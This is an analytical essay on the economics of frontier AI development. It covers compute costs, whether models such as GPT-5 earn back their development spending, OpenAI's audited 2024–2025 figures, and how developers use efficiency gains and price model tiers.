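Better chips offset part of this increase. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, so quadrupling compute over a year takes about 2.7 times the money. Better training methods also help. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. A model a quarter the size of its predecessor, trained on more text with the same compute, performed better. Improvements like this lower the cost of reaching a given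 level of capability, but a developer that wants a more capable model still has to multiply its compute. Whether it earns the money back depends on how long the model stays competitive.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Until about 2024, developers used most of a final run's compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. They have since put more into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

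Generating all those attempts is inference, so the memory bottleneck leaves arithmetic units idle during decoding. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning they use 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another, which shows how little outsiders know. On the H800 chip they assume, at $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, costs about $22 million at 25% of peak speed and $56 million at 10%. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning thus pays more for each operation.

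Reasoning training added little to the cost of a model in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on. Developers could therefore add a lot of capability for little money, and they could raise the compute for reasoning training many times over before it rivaled pre-training. Once the two are about equal, any further increase adds heavily to the total cost.

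The developer can also spend more compute when the model answers. A model that reasons for longer gets more questions right, as if it were a larger model. This avoids the cost of a larger training run but makes each answer more expensive. Suppose a small model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem that a larger one solves in 1,000, and that serving costs $2.78 per million tokens for the small model and twice that for the large one. The small model's answer costs 2.8 cents and the large one's 0.6 cents. If the larger model costs an extra $200 million to build, the savings cover that after about 9 billion answers. Long reasoning is therefore cheaper for rare, difficult questions, and extra training is cheaper for questions that customers ask constantly.

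Reasoning also raises R&D costs, because it lengthens every practice attempt in reinforcement learning. Even so, OpenAI's spending has shifted toward serving customers. R&D took nearly three quarters of its compute spending in 2024. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Based on a reported total of $16 billion for 2025, R&D compute spending rose by about 60% to $8 billion, while inference spending grew more than fourfold. User growth must explain much of the increase in inference.

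### How fast the spending has grown

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year from a larger base, and the company has committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026. Both totals include inference, so they overstate what either company pays to develop models.

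OpenAI's computing capacity has grown even faster than its spending, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Friar's 9.5-fold figure is for electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power rose 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

This spending is hard to reverse at short notice, and once a developer has rented computing capacity, it has a strong reason to keep using it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

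### Why it can't outrun the supply of chips

A company can grow faster than its suppliers only while it is small enough to take capacity from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimated compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
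| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.13 million** | **38%** |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because both share chips with a parent company. The world total is also uncertain. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half of them.

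OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's AI compute. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The limit may come sooner. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. If the world's total also grew 2.5× a year while OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute, the two companies would need every AI chip on Earth before the end of 2029.

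Long before then, they would have to outbid everyone else for chips. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the two companies are the most likely cause.

The alternative is for the world to build chips faster. To quadruple new capacity every year, with chips improving at 49% a year, the industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, around 6% of the world's output. Epoch AI says this would take dramatic economic changes. Without them, the developers' growth has to slow toward that of the chip industry. Their models would keep improving, since even flat spending adds new chips every year, but each improvement of the same size would take longer.

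### What happens when AI does the research

AI agents could make each step cheaper by finding better methods faster. The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks chosen, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's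 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better software, so software alone would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each, so a two- to threefold gain with the same chips takes four to nine times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' work about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally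 report about twelvefold.

The same mathematics gives a developer a reason to spend more on chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the labor and the same chips, progress is about 3.5 times as fast, and each additional chip contributes about 3.5 times as much as before. If Anthropic responded by buying more R&D compute, as Tadepalli argues it had strong reason to, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use separate compute.

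OpenAI's figures also point to higher spending. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at API prices, or $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, which is more than the average OpenAI employee's stock award in 2025. Agent time costs OpenAI less than the API price, but its researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as agents remove other limits.

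Staff remain expensive too. Researchers still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every employee hour by August 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

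Agents therefore probably lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability but raise the total that developers choose to spend. A developer would spend less only if it stopped at that level.

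## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, argue that each model their companies build earns back more than it cost. They say the companies lose money only because they are already paying for a much more expensive successor.

Amodei gave a numerical example in August 2025 in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, an interview with John Collison on the Cheeky Pint podcast. Dubach (2025) quotes it in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. The developer also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and spends $10 billion in 2025 on a third. The company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although each of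 the first two models brings in twice what it cost to train.

That version left out the cost of serving customers, which Amodei included in another example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," Amodei said, adding that the numbers were stylized.

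Altman's claim is similar but vaguer. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him telling reporters, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." In a later interview, which Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* transcribes, he said OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs weren't growing so much. He expects inference to take up a growing share of OpenAI's computing until inference revenue exceeds the cost of training.

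### The arithmetic of overlapping models

Let C be what a developer spends on one model, and m the gross profit that the model returns for each dollar of C. The return arrives one period later, when the developer is spending g times as much on the next model. So in that period:

cash flow = m × C − g × C = C × (m − g)

The company makes money when m is larger than g. The table starts with a $100 million model and sets m at 2, as in Amodei's first example.

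| Year | Spending if g = 10 | Gross profit | Cash flow | Spending if g = 1.5 | Gross profit | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | – | −$100 million | $100 million | – | −$100 million |
| 2 | $1,000 million | $200 million | −$800 million | $150 million | $200 million | +$50 million |
| 3 | $10,000 million | $2,000 million | −$8,000 million | $225 million | $300 million | +$75 million |

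Every model in the table is an equally good investment, but the company with fast-growing spending reports a huge loss. The other company has recovered all its money by the third year.

A company becomes profitable quickly once its spending growth falls below m. If the first company increases its spending by only 50% a year after year 3, it spends $15 billion in year 4 and collects $20 billion from the $10 billion model. In year 5 it spends $22.5 billion and collects $30 billion, which brings its total profit over the five years to $3.6 billion.

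A constant m is a strong assumption, though, because it requires customers to pay ten times as much for each model that costs ten times as much. If the $10 billion model had earned only the $2 billion that its predecessor did, m would have dropped to 0.2, and the company could not have recovered the other $8 billion by slowing down. Amodei accepts that this could happen. If models stop improving, he expects a one-time loss, after which the business returns to its earlier scale.

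His first example also seems not to have been true of Anthropic at the time. In *Revenue per megawatt*, Tunguz, an investor, puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 at minus 94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, a model with $200 million in revenue would have cost $388 million to serve, so m would have been negative. Tunguz puts the margin at 40–50% in 2025, so the argument became more plausible for Anthropic within a year.

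### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues did the most detailed outside test of the claim in their study of GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all its sales while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. It averaged nearly $1.5 billion over GPT-5's four months, for a total of about $6 billion. Inference cost about $4 billion, estimated by applying the reported full-year gross margin of 33% to that revenue. That left roughly $2 billion of gross profit, nearly all of which went to staff who worked on running and selling the models (about $1 billion), sales and marketing ($0.5 billion), and legal and office costs ($0.2 billion).

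The study estimated the cost of developing GPT-5 as OpenAI's R&D spending from April 16, when the company released o3, its previous major reasoning model, to GPT-5's launch. Because that spending was growing fast, those four months accounted for about 35% of the year's estimated $15 billion of R&D, or a little over $5 billion.

In the formula, GPT-5's m was about 0.4. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, the model would have needed about ten months to earn back $5 billion (about twelve using unrounded figures), but it was the flagship for four. To earn back twice that amount, as in Amodei's example, it would have needed $10 billion of gross profit, more than its entire revenue.

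The estimates are uncertain, but this conclusion holds across their ranges. Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly drew each cost at random from a plausible range and found a 90% interval of 25–45% for the gross margin. Payback takes about seven months at a 45% margin and thirteen at 25%. The operating margin before R&D was about −5%, with an interval from −30% to 10%. These figures exclude the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly gives Microsoft, on the grounds that this is a division of profits rather than a cost of running models.

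In the first version of the study, from January 2026, Sevilla and colleagues estimated inference costs at $3.2 billion and the gross margin at 48%, which implies payback in about seven months. But they put sales and marketing at $2.2 billion, so the business lost 11% of revenue before R&D. In March they raised the inference estimate after getting new information, and cut the marketing estimate because they decided it had included the cost of serving free users. The gross margin fell by about 18 points, while the operating margin improved by 6. Such a large revision after just over five weeks is a reason to be wary of any single margin quoted for OpenAI, but GPT-5 fell well short of earning back its development cost in both versions.

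GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5 in December, and OpenAI made about $2 billion of gross profit over the next three months. Sevilla and colleagues guess that GPT-5.2 needed at least two more months of R&D, which would bring the two models' combined cost to over $7 billion, still more than the roughly $4 billion they had earned. They thought three more months of sales might be enough to break even.

### Which costs belong to which model

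The weakest part of the study is the $5 billion. Research on o1 and o3 surely helped GPT-5, which argues for a higher figure. But some of the work OpenAI did before August will have gone into later models, which argues for a lower one. Sevilla and colleagues admit that no clean way exists to divide up the total, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

| What GPT-5 has to pay back | Cost | Months of gross profit |
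|---|---|---|
| A final training run at a tenth of R&D compute | $0.3 billion | less than 1 |
| Half of the R&D in the four months before launch | $2.5 billion | 5 |
| All of the R&D in those four months | $5 billion | 10 |
| All of OpenAI's R&D in 2025 | $15 billion | 30 |

The first row assumes that final runs took about the same share of R&D compute as in 2024. On that basis, GPT-5 paid for itself within weeks, and Altman and Amodei are right if "training" means only the final run. But that definition leaves out experiments and failed models, so it isn't a useful measure of what a model costs. GPT-5 broke even within its four months only if at least 60% of the R&D just before its launch was for later models. That share seems possible but high, given that those models had R&D of their own.

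A model's lifetime is nearly as hard to determine as its cost. The parameters don't wear out, and OpenAI was still selling GPT-5 after GPT-5.2 came out. But competition ends a model's time as a flagship. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI reportedly produced GPT-5.2 in a "code red" effort to respond to rivals. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates very fast.

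OpenAI loses revenue when customers leave GPT-5 for Gemini, but keeps it when they move to GPT-5.2, and some of the credit for that revenue should arguably go to GPT-5 for attracting them. The four-month figure does not distinguish between these cases, which probably makes GPT-5 look worse than it was.

Modeling the decline in a model's gross profit with a half-life avoids the need for a fixed end date. Suppose monthly gross profit halves every h months. The total over time is then the starting monthly rate × h ÷ 0.69. A model that cost $5 billion and starts at $0.5 billion a month needs a half-life of about seven months to recover its cost, and about fourteen months to earn twice its cost.

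Nobody has measured the half-life of a frontier model's profits. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year, which means it halves about every three months. If customers cared only about price, a model's profits would fall at least that fast unless customers used much more of it as it got cheaper. Real customers are slower to switch, and a developer that keeps releasing better models can keep its prices up, so the true half-life is probably longer. Nobody knows whether it is longer than seven months.

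### "Already profitable in the way that matters"

Some people think payback on individual models is the wrong test. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies charge more for an answer than it costs to produce, and that this is enough to keep them in business. The post's evidence is that independent cloud companies, which have little reason to sell at a loss, typically charged $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that scores only slightly below the leading developers' flagships on benchmarks. The leading developers charged $12–25 for those flagships.

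According to the post, a developer may have to keep training new models to retain its customers, but this is a problem for individual companies. If funding ran out and nobody could afford the next generation, customers would keep using the current one, and its owners would earn money from it indefinitely.

The price comparison is weaker than it looks because the models differ in size. One commenter estimated that the largest frontier models could cost 20 to 100 times as much per output token to serve as DeepSeek's, since they use many more parameters for each token. A developer charging seven times DeepSeek's price could in principle be losing money on output. (The same commenter thought that the leading developers' prices did cover their costs, partly because most API tokens are input.)

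Ed Zitron, a blogger, public relations consultant and vocal critic of the industry's finances, long claimed that developers lose money even on paying customers. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he cites Microsoft filings which imply that OpenAI lost about $12 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and argues that nothing in them suggests profitable inference. But a net loss doesn't show whether inference is profitable, because it also includes R&D and, in OpenAI's case, very large accounting charges recorded when investors' stakes rose in value.

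In June 2026 Zitron himself published better evidence, OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 and 2025, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified the figures.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.05** | **5.57** |
| R&D | 7.81 | 19.18 |
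| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.78** | **−20.92** |

Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* pointed out that OpenAI's gross margin had risen from 28% to 43%. With a positive margin, OpenAI could in principle cover its fixed costs, however large, by growing enough.

One reply from sceptics is that some of the cost of serving customers may be counted under sales and marketing. If that entire line were computing for free users, OpenAI's 2025 gross margin would have been about −1%. That assumption is extreme, and the available evidence counts against it. OpenAI booked only $0.5 billion of the $17.2 billion it owed Microsoft for the year as sales and marketing, though it may also have booked computing from other cloud companies there. And according to a press report that Obsolete's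 author quotes in the comments, OpenAI counts free users' inference as a cost of revenue. So OpenAI probably made a gross profit in 2025, and in the worst case it roughly broke even on serving customers.

The other, stronger reply is Zitron's view, as commenters on Obsolete relay it, that R&D is part of the cost of delivering a frontier model, because a developer that stops doing it soon has nothing to sell at a premium. Counting it that way gives OpenAI a gross margin of −183% in 2024 and −104% in 2025. One commenter wrote that R&D becomes worthless a few months after a competitor ships something better, and that the number to look for is the half-life of a model's advantage. Obsolete replied that revenue only has to grow faster than R&D for long enough. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold and its R&D spending 2.5-fold, but the gap between gross profit and R&D still doubled, from $6.8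 billion to $13.6 billion.

The audited figures also allow a test of the formula without assigning costs to GPT-5. If each year's R&D earns its return in the following year, OpenAI's $7.81 billion in 2024 produced $5.57 billion of gross profit in 2025, so m was about 0.7. R&D spending grew about 2.5-fold, so C × (m − g) gives a loss of $13.6 billion. Sales, marketing and administration account for the rest of the operating loss. An m of 0.7 is better than GPT-5's 0.4 but below 1, so OpenAI wouldn't have covered its R&D in 2025 even if it had kept R&D spending at its 2024 level and earned the same revenue.

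Altman's version of the claim, that OpenAI would have been "very profitable" without training, is harder to square with the figures. With no R&D and every other cost unchanged, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025. A company that stopped R&D would surely cut its marketing too, and might then make a decent profit for a while.

The accounts also show that Sevilla and colleagues underestimated R&D spending for the year by about $4 billion. They underestimated gross margin too, at least by the auditors' definition. The two errors nearly cancel out, so redoing the GPT-5 calculation with the audited figures again gives a payback time of about ten months.

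Zitron writes in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* that subscribers could use $8 to $13.50 of tokens, at API prices, for every dollar they paid. If the API margin is 50%, $8 of tokens costs $4 to serve, so a subscriber who used the full allowance would still be very unprofitable. However, the audited gross margin already averages over heavy and light users. Zitron's best example is GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which reportedly lost more than $20 a month per user on a $10 subscription in early 2023 and moved to usage-based billing in June 2026.

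### What happens when spending stops growing

Amodei expects developers to become profitable when spending levels off. He expects it to level off because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. With g = 1, cash flow is C × (m − 1), which is positive as long as m stays above 1.

He described the steady state on the Dwarkesh Podcast with round numbers. A developer pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it for inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue. The other half goes to research, and the company makes $50 billion. More generally, if a share s of the computing goes to R&D and the gross margin is μ, then

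revenue = (1 − s) × computing bill ÷ (1 − μ)

and revenue is larger than the computing bill whenever s is smaller than μ. In the example s is 50% and μ is 67%. OpenAI in 2025 split its computing about evenly with a gross margin of 43% at most, so it was on the wrong side of the line before it paid its staff. Anthropic may have crossed it since. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt of computing, against a cost of $10–15 million. That implies a gross margin of 70–80% at its best, and Anthropic did report an operating profit for one quarter of 2026.

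Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, objected that developers earn their margins only by having the best model. He suggested that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if progress slows, developers may end up competing on price, because customers can switch easily and rivals can train cheap imitations on a leader's outputs.

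Amodei's answer was that an industry with three or four firms doesn't compete its margins down to zero. He cited the cloud business and Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which each firm chooses how much to produce given what the others produce. For n equal firms selling identical products, the model gives a simple result:

margin over the cost of serving one more customer = 1 ÷ (n × ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With three firms, the margin is 33% if ε = 1 and 17% if ε = 2. These margins are above zero, as Amodei says, but well below the 67% in his example. At 33%, a developer could put at most a third of its computing into R&D without losing money, and less after paying its staff. Amodei thinks models differ from each other more than cloud services do, which would raise the margin.

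The effect of a slowdown on m therefore depends on who slows down. If one developer does it alone, rivals overtake its model sooner and m falls. A chip shortage would slow everyone and keep each model competitive for longer, so it would probably help profits more than any developer's decision to slow down, even though open-weight models would catch up sooner.

A comment under the LessWrong post explains why the steady state is so far from the present. A developer with a 50% gross margin can pay for equal amounts of inference and R&D. But suppose it will need three times as much computing next year, half of it to serve customers, and wants to use that same amount for R&D this year. R&D alone would then need 1.5 times all the computing it has now. The developer would have to serve its customers from rented capacity at a worse margin, or raise money.

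### Models that a developer can't sell

All of this assumes that a developer can sell its models, which it can no longer take for granted. In June 2026, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026), US restrictions limited access to Anthropic's latest models to a named list of about 100 American companies and government agencies. The same rules also affected OpenAI's newest models. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

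A withheld model costs as much to develop as a released one but earns almost no revenue, so its m is close to zero. A delay can also be expensive, because rivals keep working. For example, suppose a model costs $5 billion and earns $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, and a competitor will overtake it in twelve months. If it is released immediately, it earns $6 billion and recovers its cost. If a safety review holds it back for three of those months, it earns $4.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion less than it cost.

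The damage is smaller if every frontier developer faces the same limits. Their existing models then stay competitive for longer, and in the example each extra month is worth $0.5 billion. Developers of open-weight models that aren't subject to the limits would gain the most.

Developers can also get some value from a model without selling it. A stronger internal model can speed up research, and its outputs can be used to train a smaller model for release. *How the AI labs make profit*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that developers could use their models to start and run their own companies, which would bring in revenue without giving outsiders access to the models. But these businesses would take time to build, and a model a developer considers too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous to put in charge of a company.

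## Using efficiency gains for larger models or for lower costs

Suppose researchers find a method that makes computing four times as productive for both developing and serving models. The invented company, with $10 billion of revenue and a $4 billion loss, has to decide how to use the gain. Its revenue comes from selling one quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) at $10 per million, and each million costs $5 to serve. The method cuts the serving cost to $1.25 per million tokens and the cost of R&D compute for a model as good as the current one from $6 billion to $1.5 billion.

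The company could cut its price to a quarter and hope that customers use more. It could keep its price and take the savings as profit. Or it could keep spending $6 billion on R&D compute, which now buys as much as $24 billion did before, and sell a stronger model. Stronger models are usually bigger, so suppose the new model needs four times as much compute per token, which brings the serving cost back to $5.

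| $ billion a year, except where marked | Before | Lower price | Higher margin | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2.50 | $10 | $15 |
| Tokens sold (quadrillion) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Inference | −5 | −5 | −1.25 | −5 |
| R&D compute | −6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Staff, sales and administration | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Operating result** | **−4** | **+0.5** | **+4.25** | **+1** |

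The results depend on two guesses about customers, the fourfold rise in use and the 50% higher price. At $2.50 the company makes $1.25 on each million tokens, so it has to sell seven quadrillion tokens to do as well as it would at the old price. It could just manage this without buying chips by moving its spare research chips to serving, which would let it deliver up to 7.6 quadrillion tokens and make $5 billion.

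If customers won't pay extra for the stronger model, the company sells it at $10 and loses $4 billion, as before. To match the $4.25 billion profit, it would have to charge $18.25.

Keeping the efficiency gains as profit margin looks best, but only because the table holds the price of an unchanged model constant for a year. Competitors usually force that price down.

### The case for stronger models

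In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that developers spend the savings from efficiency gains, which he calls "compute multipliers", on better models. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A multiplier of two would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. On the same curve, a hypothetical fourfold multiplier would raise a $10 million model from 40% to about 52%.

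Amodei says companies use efficiency gains to build smarter models rather than to cut costs because a smarter system is worth so much more, and that only their finances limit them. He guessed that these gains were about fourfold a year, so a hypothetical method with a similar gain would represent roughly one year of ordinary progress.

The spending figures fit Amodei's account. OpenAI's R&D spending rose 2.5-fold in 2025, while methods and chips both improved. But in one of his examples, a developer used part of the gain to lower prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost every benchmark, at about a tenth of the API price. Amodei describes it as a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

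Altman's *Three Observations* (February 2025) argues more generally that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

The argument depends on the third observation, because the first alone is as discouraging as the scaling laws. Suppose the value of a model built with resources R is proportional to R^a. When a is above 1, ten times the spending brings more than ten times the value, and bigger models are always the better investment. When a is below 1, each extra dollar brings in less than the one before. Super-exponential growth in value means a eventually passes 1 and keeps rising.

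OpenAI's history provides a rough check on a. From 2023 to 2025, its annualized revenue grew about tenfold, while the electrical power of its data centers grew 9.5-fold and its computing power grew 17-fold. That gives an a of about 1 if resources mean electrical power and about 0.8 if they mean computing power. Neither estimate is well above 1, and part of the revenue growth came from the spread of a new product.

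Altman also writes about value to society, which is different from a developer's revenue. *Three Observations* compares AI to the transistor, a discovery whose gains spread so widely that people seldom think about transistor companies. This benefits everyone else, but a developer needs to keep some of the value to pay for the next model.

The case has changed since then because AI now does some of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having its models do the research that improves the next models, the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is one commentator's summary of a long legal document, and companies use prospectuses to warn about anything that might ruin them, so it is weaker evidence about strategy than a research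 budget would be.

The reasoning behind the claim is still worth taking seriously, because the table counts only the stronger model's revenue from customers. If the model also helps researchers find the next fourfold efficiency gain in six months instead of twelve, its developer cuts its serving costs sooner. The OpenAI model that helped cut the company's serving costs by 20% is a small example.

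### The case for cheaper ones

Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruption, observed that market leaders become vulnerable when they supply more performance than ordinary customers can use. Customers then stop paying for improvements, and competition moves to price and convenience. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) looked for signs of this in about six weeks of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to about 400 models. About 80% of that traffic went to models that cost under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more.

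Tunguz found that six models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one week of August 2026. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and offered about 77% of the best available quality.

Token counts understate how much buyers value the best models. A $5 token brings in ten times as much as a $0.50 token, so the 3.3% of tokens at the top earn at least as much as 33% at the lower price. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that closed models handled only about a quarter of tokens in November but took in nearly three quarters of the money. Most tasks may not need the strongest model, but a developer depends on revenue from the tasks that people will pay a lot for.

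The argument that leads are short is better supported. GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro only briefly. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most expensive model, and released Opus 5 within weeks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that it scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, just ahead of Fable 5.

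Followers take longer. Amodei judged in early 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported that Vercel, a cloud company that hosts websites and apps, put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. If GPT-5's gross profit had halved every six weeks from its starting rate of $0.5 billion a month, the model would have earned about $1 billion in total, a fifth of what it cost to develop. But traffic is not a direct measure of profit, and much of it probably moved to a newer model from the same developer. For example, Anthropic kept the customers who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5.

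### What businesses bought in 2026

The best public evidence on what buyers will pay comes from Ramp, whose corporate cards and expense software record what its business customers spend. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic in July 2026. Anthropic sells its models in tiers, from Fable at the top through Opus and Sonnet to Haiku.

| Model | Share of spending on Anthropic, July 2026 |
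|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 (released July 24) | 3.5% |
| Four other models | 4.7% |
| Not in the list | 37.0% |

Businesses spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on the stronger Fable 5. They were also slower to switch than Vercel's users, still spending more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on its successor.

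Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* uses a different sample, drawn from software that tracks token use, and puts Fable 5 at 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11.4% of Anthropic spending. If the unlisted 37% in the other sample is mostly spending that Ramp couldn't assign to a model, Fable's share of the rest is 12.7%, close to the 11.4% here.

If Fable's 6% of tokens bring in 11.4% of the money, a Fable token earns about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. That matches the list prices in Fortune (2026), which are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, against $5 and $25 for Opus 5. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the dollars, so it earned slightly less per token than OpenAI's other models. This could be because agents use it heavily and mostly reread cached text, which is cheap.

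Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable 5 had shown an upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI. To sell a more expensive model, a developer would have to outperform Fable 5 and keep competitors from coming close.

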